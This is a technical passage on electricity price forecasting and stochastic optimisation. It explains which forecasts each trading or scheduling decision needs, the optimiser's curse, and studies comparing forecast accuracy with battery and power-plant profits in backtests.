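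Pflug and Pichler's nested distance is designed for this problem because it compares two processes stage by stage, including what is known about the future at each stage. At noon, the evening price is equally likely to be 30 or 80 euros in the first process but already certain in the second. Turning one evening distribution into the other means shifting the price by 25 euros on average, so the nested distance is about 25, which is large enough to account for the difference in profit.

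A similar problem arises when a forecaster supplies 1,000 simulated price paths. Almost every path has its own noon price, so a program that lets later decisions depend on the path will treat the noon price as a perfect forecast of evening prices. To avoid overestimating profits, the planner has to group the paths into a branching tree, in which several futures follow from each point.

Measuring the VSS is also harder with many stages. Maggioni, Allevi and Bertocchi (2011), in *The value of information in multi-stage linear stochastic programming*, warn against taking only the first decision from the mean-value plan and letting all the later ones adapt to each scenario. The later decisions may then use information that the planner would not yet have, so the mean-value plan can seem better than the stochastic one. They define a separate VSS for each stage by keeping the mean-value decisions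 up to that stage and optimising the rest. Keeping too many of these decisions may leave no feasible plan.

### Sampled scenarios and the optimiser's curse

Most stochastic programs use a sample of scenarios in place of the full forecast distribution, which adds an error even if the forecast is perfect. The program picks the plan that does best in the sample, and that plan is more likely than others to do better there than it would under the full distribution. Its estimated profit is therefore too high on average, a bias known as the optimiser's curse.

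Let *J*(*a*) be the true expected profit of plan *a*, *Ĵ*(*a*) its average profit over the sampled scenarios, and *â* the plan with the highest *Ĵ*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat J(a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a J(a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[J(\hat a)]$$

The left side is the average estimated profit of the chosen plans. In every sample, the chosen plan's estimated profit is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, whose estimates average out to its true expected profit. The left side is therefore at least as large as the best possible expected profit. The right side is what the chosen plans actually earn on average, which cannot exceed that best possible profit.

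Suppose the gas plant's owner draws a few prices from the true distribution, in which 30 and 80 are equally likely, and commits if that would be profitable in the sample. The best possible average profit is 500 euros.

| Prices in the sample | Average promised profit | Average delivered profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | €750 | €375 |
| 10 | €537 | €414 |
| 50 | €501 | €496 |

With two prices, the owner sees 80 twice a quarter of the time and expects to earn 2,000 euros, but the plant earns only 500 on average. Another quarter of the time, the owner sees 30 twice and wrongly leaves the plant off. The owner then expects nothing and earns nothing, so these cases don't offset the overestimates.

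The bias grows with the number of plans. If ten plans each truly earn 500 euros, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 100 euros, the highest estimate averages about 654 euros. An analyst who tries many trading rules on the same past prices and reports only the best one makes the same mistake.

The furniture company was disappointed for a different reason, which is that its model ignored uncertainty in demand. Even if the company had known the mean exactly, the model would have overestimated how well the plan would do. A planner who uses a calibrated forecast in full avoids the optimiser's curse. The bias returns with a small sample of scenarios because, like the 20 sampled prices in the earlier example, the sample is not a calibrated forecast.

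Planners can measure the sampling error by testing the chosen plan on new scenarios. *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999) uses sampling to estimate how far a plan might be from the best one. The inequality above implies that the profit a plan earns on the sample used to choose it, averaged over many separate samples, is an upper bound on the best possible profit. A plan's average profit in new scenarios estimates what it really earns. For the gas plant with ten sampled prices, these averages are 537 and 414 euros, so the owner loses at most 123 euros through sampling, and the actual loss is 86 euros.

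EVPI and VSS are subject to the same errors, because planners calculate them from scenarios too. The gamma-opt notes recommend checking both on a different set of scenarios from the one used for planning. If the new scenarios come from the same forecast, this check can reveal only the sampling error. Suppose a forecast gives the high price a probability of 50% when the true probability is 20%. However many scenarios the forecast generates, the plant's owner will expect a profit of 500 euros an hour, while the plant loses an average of 400. To find that error, the owner has to compare expected profits with profits at actual prices.

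## Which price forecast each electricity decision needs

Many electricity companies don't need price scenarios, which take effort to produce and add sampling error. A price taker that fixes its volumes before the auction and cares only about expected profit needs just the expected price for each hour.

### Fixed volumes

Let *v*ₜ be the volume a company sells in hour *t*, with purchases counted as negative, and let *P*ₜ be the price. Fuel, start-ups and everything else cost *C*(*v*), which depends on the volumes but not on the prices. The profit is

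$$\pi(v, P) = \sum_t P_t\, v_t - C(v)$$

The company chooses *v* before it sees any price, so the volumes are constants when it takes the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(v, P)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}[P_t]\, v_t - C(v)$$

Two forecasts with the same expected prices give every schedule the same expected profit, so they lead to the same choice, even if they differ in how wide the distributions are or how prices in different hours move together. Beykirch and colleagues note that this applies to battery trading and to power plants with start-up costs, and that more complicated costs or technical limits would not change the argument.

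In the earlier example, planning for the mean price of 55 euros cost the gas plant's owner 500 euros an hour because the owner could wait to see the price before deciding how much to produce. If the owner instead had to commit in advance to selling either 100 megawatt-hours or nothing, selling would lose an average of 500 euros. The best plan would be to stay off, which is also the mean-value plan, so the value of the stochastic solution would be zero.

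The number has to be the mean, not the median. Suppose the price is always 50 euros in one hour, and in another it is 45 on nine days out of ten and 145 on the tenth. A company with one megawatt-hour to sell should choose the second hour, where the mean price is 55. A forecaster who minimises the average absolute error will report the median, 45, and the company will choose the first hour. Modelling the whole distribution can still be a good way to estimate the mean when prices spike like this, even though the company uses only the mean.

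### A battery that trades once a day

A small battery shows how little of a forecast a decision can depend on. It holds one megawatt-hour, loses no energy, charges fully in one hour and discharges in a later one. The true expected prices over four hours are 20, 25, 60 and 70 euros, and the errors in the table are measured against them:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Mean absolute error | Hours chosen | Expected profit |
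|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected price | €20 | €25 | €60 | €70 | – | 1 and 4 | €50 |
| Forecast A | €0 | €25 | €60 | €110 | €15 | 1 and 4 | €50 |
| Forecast B | €24 | €22 | €66 | €64 | €4.75 | 2 and 3 | €35 |

B's errors are less than a third of A's on average, but an owner who follows B earns 15 euros less. Hirsch and Ziel make the more general point that the owner will still place the best orders if a forecast has the right prices for the cheapest and most expensive hours and its other prices are anywhere in between.

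A short calculation shows which errors can cost money. Let μₜ be the true expected price, *m*ₜ the forecast, *v*\* the best schedule and *v̂* the schedule chosen from the forecast. Under the forecast, *v̂* has at least as high a profit as *v*\*, and it follows that

$$\text{regret} \le \sum_t (\mu_t - m_t)(v^*_t - \hat v_t)$$

Forecast errors matter only in hours where the two schedules differ. With forecast A they never differ, so the regret is zero. With forecast B the bound is 19 euros and the actual regret is 15 euros. A forecast that was 30 euros too high in every hour would cost the owner nothing, because this battery sells exactly as much as it buys and a constant error therefore cancels out.

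The owner may need to know more than the ranking of the hours. Hirsch and Ziel say that a correct ranking guarantees the same revenue, but this depends on their assumption that the battery buys in the cheapest hour and sells later in the most expensive one. Suppose instead that the most expensive hour comes before the cheapest, with expected prices of 30, 50, 20 and 45 euros. The best plan is to buy in the third hour and sell in the fourth, for a profit of 25 euros. A forecast of 30, 50, 29 and 45 ranks the hours correctly, but its user buys in the first hour and sells in the second, for a profit of 20 euros.

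Energy losses also make price levels matter. If a battery returns 80% of its energy and the expected prices are 60 and 70 euros, it should stay idle. An owner with a forecast of 50 and 80 would trade and lose an average of 4 euros, even though the forecast ranks the two prices correctly.

The battery's storage capacity relative to its power also matters. A third forecast, C, predicts 20, 60, 25 and 70 euros for the four hours in the table. It has the cheapest and most expensive hours right but swaps the two in the middle, so the owner of the original battery would earn 50 euros with it. If the battery instead needs two hours to charge and two to discharge, trading half a megawatt-hour in each hour, its best expected profit is 42.50 euros. Forecast B achieves this because its mistakes are within the cheap pair of hours and within the expensive pair. With forecast C, the owner buys in the first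 and third hours, sells in the second and fourth, and earns 7.50 euros. Hirsch and Ziel see this as the main practical risk of choosing a forecast by its battery profits, since a forecast that did well can do badly after a small change in the equipment.

Scenarios can even lead to worse decisions in a problem like this. Suppose each price has a standard deviation of 20 euros and the owner averages 20 scenarios drawn from a perfect forecast. Each hour's average will typically be off by about 4.50 euros, while the expected prices of the two cheapest hours are only 5 euros apart. If the prices are normally distributed and independent between hours, the owner will rank those two hours in the wrong order about one time in five.

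### When the expected price is not enough

The argument for expected prices requires a risk-neutral price taker whose profit is linear in the price once it has made its decision. Several common features of electricity trading break one of these conditions:

- Recourse lets the company change its output after it has seen the price, as the gas plant's owner could.
- Orders with a price limit have a similar effect, because the volume traded depends on the price.
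- Start-up costs tie the hours together, since a plant that is already running does not have to pay them again. They matter for the price forecast only if the company's output depends on the price.
- Asymmetric imbalance costs make a shortfall more or less expensive than a surplus of the same size. The company then needs a distribution for its demand or renewable output, though not necessarily for the price.
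- Price impact means that the company's own order changes the price it gets.
- Risk aversion makes a loss weigh more heavily than an equal gain.

A seller large enough to move the price can still use expected prices, but it needs one for each volume it might sell. Its expected revenue from selling a volume *v* is *v* times the expected price given that sale. Suppose a sale of 50 megawatt-hours lowers the price from 100 to 60 euros on half of all days and leaves it at 40 on the rest. The expected price is 70 euros without the sale and 50 with it. To calculate the expected price with the sale, a forecaster has to consider both kinds of day, because the supply curve is steep on one and flat on the other. Hirsch and Ziel ignore price impact for a 10-megawatt-hour battery but say that larger ones would have to include it.

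### Bids that depend on the price

The day-ahead auction lets companies submit a bidding curve, which gives a volume for each possible price. Beykirch and colleagues asked what the simplest sufficient forecast would be for each common combination of equipment and market access. They assume the company is a risk-neutral price taker, and they define demand as residual demand, which is what the company's customers use minus what its own wind and solar plants produce.

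| Equipment | Fixed schedule, known demand | Bidding curve, known demand | Fixed schedule, uncertain demand | Bidding curve, uncertain demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No storage or start-up costs | Expected prices | No forecast | Expected prices, and a demand distribution for each hour | Joint distribution of price and demand for each hour |
| Plant with start-up costs | Expected prices | Joint price distribution for neighbouring hours | Expected prices, and a joint demand distribution for neighbouring hours | Joint distribution of prices and demand for neighbouring hours |
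| Storage | Expected prices | Joint price distribution for all hours | Expected prices, and a joint demand distribution for all hours | Joint distribution of prices and demand for all hours |

The case that needs no forecast is a plant that can start and stop for free. If its fuel costs *c* per megawatt-hour and it sells *q*(*P*) at price *P*, its expected profit in one hour is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P - c)\,q(P)\big]$$

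The plant should sell as much as it can at any price above *c* and nothing at any price below it. This rule is best whatever the price turns out to be, so it does not depend on the probabilities of different prices. The owner therefore offers the full output at the fuel cost. An owner of several such plants offers each one at its own cost, and the combined offers form a staircase. Beykirch and colleagues add that the result also applies to plants, such as those burning lignite, whose start-up costs are so high that they almost never stop.

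This plant can react freely to the price and still needs no forecast, because it commits to nothing beforehand. A price forecast is useful when the company must decide something in advance and the payoff depends on how it can react later.

Start-up costs create this kind of dependence. Suppose a 100-megawatt plant has a fuel cost of 50 euros per megawatt-hour and costs 3,500 euros to start. It can sell in two consecutive hours, and the price in each is 40 or 80 euros with equal probability. One hour at 80 euros earns a margin of 3,000 euros, which doesn't cover the start-up cost, but two earn 6,000. The marginal forecasts are the same whether the two prices always match or always differ, but the best bid changes. If they always match, an owner who offers the plant at 70 euros in both hours earns 2,500 euros on half the days and nothing on the others, an average of 1,250. If they always differ,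 the same offers lose 500 euros every day, and the owner should not bid.

An owner with only the marginal forecasts might treat the prices in the two hours as independent. Under that assumption, the offers at 70 euros have an expected profit of 375 euros, so the owner makes them. Prices in neighbouring hours usually move together. If they do here, the decision is still right, although the estimated profit is far too low. The joint forecast would have been worth money only if the prices moved in opposite directions.

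With storage, the dependence can extend across the whole day, because a battery can only sell electricity it has already bought. Suppose a lossless one-megawatt-hour battery can buy at noon, when the price is equally likely to be 20 or 50 euros, and sell in the evening, when it is equally likely to be 40 or 70. Orders without price limits earn 20 euros a day on average, however the two prices are related, because the expected prices are 35 and 55.

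Orders with price limits, by contrast, require a joint forecast of the prices. The owner could offer to buy at noon for at most 30 euros and to sell in the evening for at least 60. If a low noon price always comes before a high evening price, the auction accepts both orders on half the days and neither on the rest. The battery then earns 50 euros on the days it trades and avoids a loss of 10 on the others, for an average of 25 a day. If the two prices are instead low together and high together, the auction accepts exactly one of the orders every day. The battery ends half the days full, and on the other half its owner has sold power the battery doesn't have. With more trading hours, whether the battery can deliver depends on which orders the auction accepted in all the earlier ones, so the joint forecast has to cover every hour.

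### When demand or output is uncertain

A company that buys a fixed volume for uncertain demand still needs only the expected price. Suppose a retailer expects a price of 60 euros per megawatt-hour, will pay 100 for any shortfall and will get 30 back for any surplus. Each missing megawatt-hour costs it 40 euros more than buying ahead, and each surplus one loses it 30. Under the newsvendor rule, it should buy the 40/(40 + 30) quantile of demand, or about the 57th percentile. Only the mean of the purchase price affects this volume, even if prices tend to be high when demand is high.

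If the grid operator charges one uncertain price β for shortfalls and pays the same price for surpluses, the retailer does not even need to forecast demand to choose its purchase. When it buys *V* and its customers use *D*, it pays

$$P\,V + \beta\,(D - V) = (P - \beta)\,V + \beta D$$

The last term does not depend on *V*, so only the difference between the two expected prices matters. Beykirch and colleagues call the version with a known β unrealistic because the company would only be arbitraging between the two markets.

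A company that submits a bidding curve needs to know how price and output move together, which separate forecasts of the two would not show. The curve lets it offer different amounts at different prices, so it can use the price as a sign of how much power it will have. For example, a wind farm in a region that tends to be windy when the rest of the country is calm might produce 60 megawatt-hours when the price is 80 euros and 20 when the price is 40. If it offers 20 at any price and another 40 at prices above 60, its sales will match its output in both cases. Most wind farms produce less when prices are high and would like to sell less then, but auctions do not accept an offer that shrinks as the price rises.

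The table's entries for plants with start-up costs and uncertain demand understate how detailed the forecast must be. Beykirch and colleagues treat the plant's state in each hour as depending on that hour's demand. But an operator may keep the plant running through a single hour of low demand to avoid a restart, and shut it down when demand is low all night. The expected cost then depends on how long low demand lasts, which cannot be determined from distributions for pairs of neighbouring hours.

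### Risk aversion and the link between hours

An owner who worries about bad days needs to know more about prices even if the volumes are fixed. A common measure of how bad they are is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average profit over a stated share of the worst outcomes. With 100 equally likely scenarios and a share of 5%, it is the average of the five lowest profits. For a profit *R* and a share *k*, a standard formula is

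$$\mathrm{CVaR}_k(R) = \max_t \Big\{ t - \tfrac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t - R)^+\big] \Big\}$$

The best *t* is the profit that separates the worst outcomes from the rest. The owner can add the formula to a linear program with one extra variable for each scenario. Hirsch and Ziel use CVaR in their battery model partly for this reason. Their mixed-integer linear program can't directly optimise a trade-off between mean and variance, or the profit at a single low quantile.

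For a battery that returns a share *r* of its energy, the variance of the profit on one megawatt-hour bought is

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_b^2 + r^2 \sigma_s^2 - 2\,r\,\rho\,\sigma_b\,\sigma_s$$

Here σ_b and σ_s are the standard deviations of the buying and selling prices, and ρ is their correlation. If both prices are higher than expected, charging costs more but discharging also earns more, so a positive correlation makes the battery's profit steadier. Hirsch and Ziel compare the battery to a portfolio that holds one asset and has sold another short. (The plus sign before the last term in one of their formulas is a misprint.)

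Suppose a lossless battery has an expected profit of 50 euros and both prices are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. The correlation makes a large difference to the worst 5% of days:

| Correlation between the two prices | Expected profit | Standard deviation of profit | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €50 | €28.3 | −€8.3 |
| 0.4 | €50 | €21.9 | €4.8 |
| 0.8 | €50 | €12.6 | €23.9 |

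An owner who maximises expected profit trades in all three cases. An owner who maximises CVaR stays idle if the correlation is zero, because trading would then have a CVaR below zero, and an idle battery has a CVaR of zero. If the true correlation is 0.8 but this owner has only marginal forecasts and treats the hours as independent, the battery stays idle when it should trade.

Two errors in a joint forecast can also cancel. The variance of the profit is 160 both with standard deviations of 20 euros and a correlation of 0.8, and with standard deviations of 10 euros and a correlation of 0.2. The second forecast halves the uncertainty in each price and gets the correlation wrong, but it gives the same distribution of profit for this pair of hours as the first. Hirsch and Ziel use a similar example to support their doubts about judging forecasts by battery profits.

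A single day may also be the wrong period for measuring risk. If days are independent, the battery with uncorrelated prices earns an average of 18,250 euros a year, with a standard deviation of only about 540. A company that could survive a few bad days would give up most of those earnings if it used each day's CVaR to decide not to trade.

### How much the extra detail is worth

The expected price may be nearly good enough even when the best decision theoretically requires a price distribution. Beykirch and colleagues tested this by simulating a power plant bidding in two consecutive periods. The plant was off at the start and had no customers to supply. They held the total cost of starting the plant and running it in both periods constant, and varied the start-up cost's share of that total. Relative to a total cost of 100, the expected price was 45 in each period, with a standard deviation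 of 10. Running the plant would therefore lose money at expected prices, but if the two prices were independent, their sum would exceed 100 about 24% of the time.

The true prices followed a joint normal distribution. One version of the plant's owner knew this distribution, another knew each period's distribution but treated the periods as independent, and a third knew only the expected prices. All three optimised their bids over 300 scenarios. Beykirch and colleagues then calculated the average profit of each set of bids over 10,000 new draws from the true distribution, and averaged the results of ten runs.

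As the theory predicts, the probabilistic forecasts brought no gain when starting was free. The gain was small when start-up costs were a small share of the total and grew with that share. It was smaller when the prices in the two periods were more strongly correlated. The joint forecast was clearly better than the marginal one only when the correlation was very strong. The simulation has only two periods and assumes perfectly known distributions, so it gives an idea of when the type of forecast matters, but not a realistic figure for the gain at a plant that runs all day.

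An earlier test with real prices, in *Evaluation of Electricity Price Forecasts with Multi-Stage Stochastic Programs* (Beykirch, Janke and Steinke, 2019), modelled a 200-megawatt gas plant with start-up costs in Germany in the first half of 2019. The plant could sell in the day-ahead auction and, in one version, also offer reserve capacity, which the grid operator buys to correct imbalances. Each plan used 500 scenarios. The simplest set consisted of a recent day's prices plus independent random errors. The next replaced the recent prices with a regression forecast. The most detailed set used predicted quantiles for each price and a correlation matrix to link them.

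| Scenarios | Day-ahead only | Day-ahead and reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Copied prices, independent errors | −€258,804 | −€612,710 |
| Regression forecast, independent errors | €624,890 | €639,764 |
| Predicted quantiles, linked prices | €704,718 | €829,441 |
| Perfect foresight | €773,603 | €1,278,955 |

In the day-ahead market, the plant's owner earned about 80,000 euros (13%) more using the most detailed scenarios than using the regression forecast with independent errors. Beykirch and colleagues attributed the gain to an accurate correlation structure, but the detailed set also had different distributions for the individual prices, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The copied prices, used with the same optimisation method, gave a worse result than leaving the plant idle.

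The value of the second market also depended on the forecast. Access to it added about 125,000 euros with the most detailed scenarios but only 15,000 with the regression forecast. With the copied prices, it increased the loss by 354,000 euros. These figures cover a single half-year, when conditions for gas plants were unusually good.

In a research summary on the TU Darmstadt page *M.Sc. Mario Beykirch*, Beykirch names computing time, complexity and sampling errors as drawbacks of more detailed forecasts, and recommends such forecasts only if they improve the decision at hand. The page also lists a 2024 article by Beykirch, Bott, Janke and Steinke in *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems*, which continues the work on the value of probabilistic forecasts for bidding and scheduling.

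Beykirch's doctoral dissertation, *On the Value of Probabilistic Forecasts for the Stochastic Optimization* (2025), compared forecasts for scheduling the energy system of a real university campus. Probabilistic demand forecasts improved the schedules significantly, while expected values were enough for electricity prices, which agrees with the theory for fixed schedules. Forecasts that linked demand in different hours did no better than separate hourly distributions. In two artificial test cases, the CRPS was often the best of the scores considered for choosing a forecast, but its performance depended heavily on the test case and its parameters.

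*Quantifying the value of probabilistic forecasts when trading renewable hybrid power parks* (2024) examines parks with wind, solar and battery storage in the Nordic day-ahead markets. An advanced probabilistic model was not significantly better than a simple probabilistic benchmark.

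## Point price forecasts: accuracy and profit in market backtests

A backtest applies a price forecast and a trading rule to past prices and adds up the profit the trades would have made. In backtests on electricity markets, the most accurate forecast often isn't the most profitable. The error measure may score something the trader doesn't use, the trading rule may use the forecast poorly, or the difference in profit may be due to luck.

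### How a backtest works

Serafin and Weron (2025) used a typical design in *Loss functions in regression models*, with German day-ahead prices from 2018 to 2024. To forecast the prices for 1 January 2021, they fitted a regression to the previous 1,092 days. A trading rule then picked one hour for charging a battery and a later hour for discharging it, and they calculated the profit at the actual prices. They repeated the process for each day until the end of 2024, moving the window forward by one day each time, so each forecast used only earlier data.

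They also calculated the perfect-foresight profit and the profits of two rules that needed no forecasting model. One rule copied the previous day's price differences, and the other always traded in the hours with the lowest and highest average prices over the window.

A backtest uses only one price history. A few volatile months can supply most of the profit, and nobody can rerun 2022 to see whether the result would recur. The result also applies only to the asset and trading rule tested. Past prices can't react to simulated trades, so the backtest assumes the trader is a price taker.

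### Early profit comparisons

Kalczynski and Zerom (2015), in *Price forecast valuation for the NYISO electricity market*, simulated a thermal power plant in the New York market over a long period, using several price forecasts and perfect information. They ranked the forecasts by operating profit and found that better accuracy did not guarantee more profit. Theory predicts this, because an error costs money only if it leads the operator to run the plant at the wrong time.

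The 2022 review by Maciejowska and colleagues describes other attempts to estimate the financial effect of forecast errors. Zareipour and colleagues studied a factory with its own generators and a municipal water plant, and found that a 1% improvement in percentage error cut electricity costs by only 0.1% to 0.35%. Uniejewski and colleagues added artificial errors to a perfect forecast for a buyer choosing between the futures price and the day-ahead price. For a buyer with a constant demand of one gigawatt, reducing the average error by 0.20 euros per megawatt-hour was worth about 90,000 euros in 2016, or roughly one cent per megawatt-hour. Chitsaz and colleagues found a much larger effect for a storage operator in Ontario, which achieved 62% of the possible saving with their forecasts and 43% with the grid operator's published ones.

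Kath and Ziel (2018), in *The value of forecasts*, studied German contracts for single quarter-hours. Companies could trade these in an auction on the afternoon before delivery or in continuous trading afterwards. Kath and Ziel forecast both prices, then sold in the market with the higher forecast or bought in the one with the lower forecast. Their backtest covered 602 days from October 2016 to May 2018. For continuous trading they used the average price of all trades, which a real trader can only approximate. The average prices, in euros per megawatt-hour, were:

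| Strategy | Buyer pays | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the auction | €34.66 | €34.66 |
| Always use continuous trading | €34.81 | €34.81 |
| Follow the best forecasts | €34.36 | €35.11 |
| Perfect foresight | €30.74 | €38.73 |

Kath and Ziel put the gain at 325,080 euros, or 45 cents per megawatt-hour, for a company that buys or sells a constant 50 megawatts. This is the gain over always using the worse of the two markets. Compared with always using the better one, the gain is 30 cents per megawatt-hour, or about 217,000 euros, which is less than 8% of what perfect foresight would have added.

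Their rule depends only on which of the two prices is higher, so a forecast can become more accurate without changing any trades. When they added prices from an early Austrian auction to the model, the root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) fell by 3% for the auction and stayed the same for continuous trading. The average selling price rose by 2 cents. Most of the gain came from the night, early morning and evening. Around midday, trading on the forecasts gained almost nothing or lost money. The overall gains were significant in simple t-tests, but these tests assume that quarter-hours are independent, and prices in neighbouring ones usually move together.

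### Germany, Spain and New England

*Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (Serafin and Nitka, 2025) compared seven forecasting methods in three markets from 2021 to 2024. All seven used the same type of regression but were fitted to different past days. The simplest used the last 728 days. Two others averaged forecasts from windows of several lengths, and the other four selected past days that resembled the day being forecast, or gave them more weight.

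The trading rule chose the two hours with the largest forecast price difference, after losses of 10% on charging and 10% on discharging. It traded only if the forecast margin was at least 50 euros, which was also the assumed cost of one battery cycle. These are the results for Germany in 2024:

| Training data | RMSE | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Last 728 days | 36.77 | €19,613 |
| Average over 6 window lengths | 34.77 | €20,140 |
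| Average over 673 window lengths | 34.55 | €20,265 |
| Similar days, averaged over several sample sizes | 34.00 | €20,553 |
| 182 most similar days | 34.74 | €20,090 |
| 364 most similar days | 34.94 | €20,624 |
| All days, weighted by similarity | 34.22 | €20,355 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | €25,659 |

The method that averaged over several samples of similar days had the lowest RMSE in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and year, but it did not earn the highest total profit in any of them.

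Serafin and Nitka measured how much each method improved on the simplest one. In Germany, they saw no correlation between gains in accuracy and economic gains. The relation was more visible in Spain and New England, although several of the more accurate forecasts there earned less than the simplest method.

Pooling the years hides part of the German pattern. In each of the four years, the simplest method had both the largest RMSE and the lowest total profit. Among the other six methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and total profit was 0.67 in 2022 and within 0.1 of zero in the other three years. RMSE therefore identified the worst method each year, but usually did not help in choosing among the rest.

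Luck could explain much of the order among those six. In 2024 the most accurate method traded on about 276 days, and its daily profits had a standard deviation of about 92 euros. If daily profits are independent, its yearly profit has a standard deviation of about 1,500 euros. Comparing two methods on the same days removes much of this variation, because they often choose the same hours. But if they choose different hours on a third of days, and their profits on those days typically differ by 30 euros, the difference between their yearly profits would still vary by about 330 euros through luck alone. The profits of the top three methods in 2024 were within 270 euros of each other, and the paper has no significance tests for the profits.

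The New England results depend on even fewer trades. With perfect foresight, the battery would have traded there on only 25 days in 2021. The paper's headline figure of up to 80% of the maximum profit matches only the German results. The best method each year earned 71% to 84% of the maximum in Germany, 38% to 63% in Spain and 32% to 68% in New England.

### Scoring the shape of the day

Forecasters disagree about which error measure suits traders. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, a 2020 review, recommends the mean absolute error because most traders' profits and costs depend linearly on prices. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) prefers the root mean square error because absolute error rewards forecasts of the median, while market participants usually care about the mean. The second argument is right for a company with fixed volumes. But both measures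 penalise a constant error across the day, even though such an error hardly matters to a battery owner.

Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, looked for measures that track battery profits better. They produced 192 forecasts of German prices for 2020 to 2024, using three types of model with different settings and training periods. They simulated two 3-megawatt-hour batteries, one that charges in an hour and one that takes three, each completing one cycle a day.

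In one example, two forecasts have the same RMSE of 10 and mean absolute error of 9. The first has errors of the same sign all day, so it follows the rise and fall of prices, and its user earns 24.68 euros per megawatt-hour. The second forecast's errors vary in sign, and its user earns 0.16 euros per megawatt-hour.

They compared the usual error measures with four others:

- Error dispersion is the logarithm of the determinant of the error covariance matrix. It falls when errors get smaller or when errors in different hours move together.
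- Daily rank correlation compares the order of the 24 forecast prices with the order of the actual ones.
- Extreme-hour distance is the number of hours between the forecast and actual times of the lowest price, plus the same for the highest price.
- Extreme-hour price gap is the difference in actual price between those hours.

The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the 192 forecasts agreed with their ranking by profit, averaged over rolling one-year periods. A positive value means that better scores tended to go with higher profits.

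| Measure | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Error dispersion | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Daily rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Extreme-hour distance | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Extreme-hour price gap | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The extreme-hour price gap does best partly because it is almost the same as lost profit. If the cheapest hour comes before the most expensive one, a one-hour battery that trades in the wrong hours loses these price differences, apart from a small adjustment for energy losses. The measure is hardly easier to calculate than profit. The daily rank correlation is more informative because it needs no details of the battery and ignores errors that don't change the order of the hours.

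Some of these relations weakened as the market changed. For the one-hour battery, the figure for extreme-hour distance fell from 0.75 to 0.1 within a year near the end of the data. Solar power had created a second cheap period around midday, so a forecast that picked the night instead could be many hours off but cost the owner very little. The figure for daily rank correlation also fell, to 0.26 by the end of 2024, while the figure for the price gap stayed above 0.90.

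Maciejowska and colleagues calculated the scores and the profits over the same days. If a forecast happens to pick the right hour on a very volatile day, both its price gap and its profit improve. The high correlations therefore don't prove that the forecast with the best score last year will earn more next year. The first version of the paper called the new measures more effective for selecting forecasts, but the revised abstract of 2026 says only that they "may improve forecast selection".

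A controlled test from Denmark avoids this problem. *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?* (2026) simulates a plant with wind turbines and an electrolyser, which uses electricity to make hydrogen. The operator needs a forecast of the balancing price to decide how much hydrogen to produce. The paper compares two kinds of artificial forecast error. One is random noise in every hour, and the other is a scaled version of the price change since the previous hour, so it is large only when the price moves sharply.

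As the mean absolute error rose to about 55 euros per megawatt-hour, profit fell much more slowly when the errors were concentrated in a few price spikes than when they were random noise. Random noise could change the decision in any hour when the balancing price was close to the value of the hydrogen. The plant, prices and trading method were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the errors were distributed across hours.

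For batteries in intraday trading, *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026) finds a clearly visible relation between daily profits and both absolute and squared forecast errors, contrary to an earlier study. But even if profits are higher on days with smaller errors, the forecasting method with the smallest average error may not earn the most.

### Choosing the training loss

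A forecaster can also change what the model minimises while it learns. Serafin and Weron trained the same kind of regression on squared, absolute and percentage errors, on the pinball loss, and on a "directional" loss of their own. Some versions forecast each hour's price, and others forecast the price difference between two hours directly. For a forecast difference ŷ and an actual difference *y*, the directional loss is

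$$L(\hat y, y) = |y - \hat y| + \max(0,\, -3\,y\,\hat y)$$

The second term adds a penalty when the forecast has the wrong sign, which would lead the owner to buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one.

The backtest included a cost of 100 euros per battery cycle, based on battery cells that cost 300 euros per kilowatt-hour and last 3,000 cycles. In 2023 and 2024, the directional loss and the pinball loss at low quantile levels gave the highest total profits. In 2022, when prices were extremely volatile, squared error applied to price differences worked best. If cycles were free, the models that traded most often earned the most.

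A short calculation explains why the directional loss and the low quantiles gave similar results. For a positive forecast, the expected directional loss is lowest where

$$F(\hat y) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{3}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0, -Y)]$$

The forecast is therefore a quantile below the median whenever the difference could be negative. If the expectation on the right is 0.1 in the model's units, the forecast is the 35% quantile. Both loss functions produce cautious forecasts, so the owner trades less often.

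Cautious forecasts raised profit partly because of the trading rule. The owner traded whenever the forecast margin exceeded a threshold, and Serafin and Weron tried thresholds from 40 to 100 euros. With a threshold of 50 and a cycle cost of 100, even a trader with perfect foresight accepts a margin of 55 euros and loses 45. A trader with a forecast of 49 would have skipped that trade. This is how some models achieved a higher profit per trade than perfect foresight in 2021. A risk-neutral owner should set the threshold equal to the cycle cost and use the expected margin, which is the forecast that minimises expected squared error.

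Even so, the models trained on squared error did not quite forecast the expected price, because Serafin and Weron compressed extreme prices before fitting the models and then reversed the transformation. Reversing it on the average of the compressed prices does not give the average price. They mention a more accurate way to reverse the transformation.

They recommend judging forecasts by profit per trade or by the Sharpe ratio (here, the average profit per trade divided by its standard deviation). Profit per trade is a doubtful target for a risk-neutral owner, since skipping a trade that would earn 5 euros can raise the average while lowering the total. They object that total profit favours frequent trading, but this is a problem mainly when the backtest leaves out the cost of each cycle.

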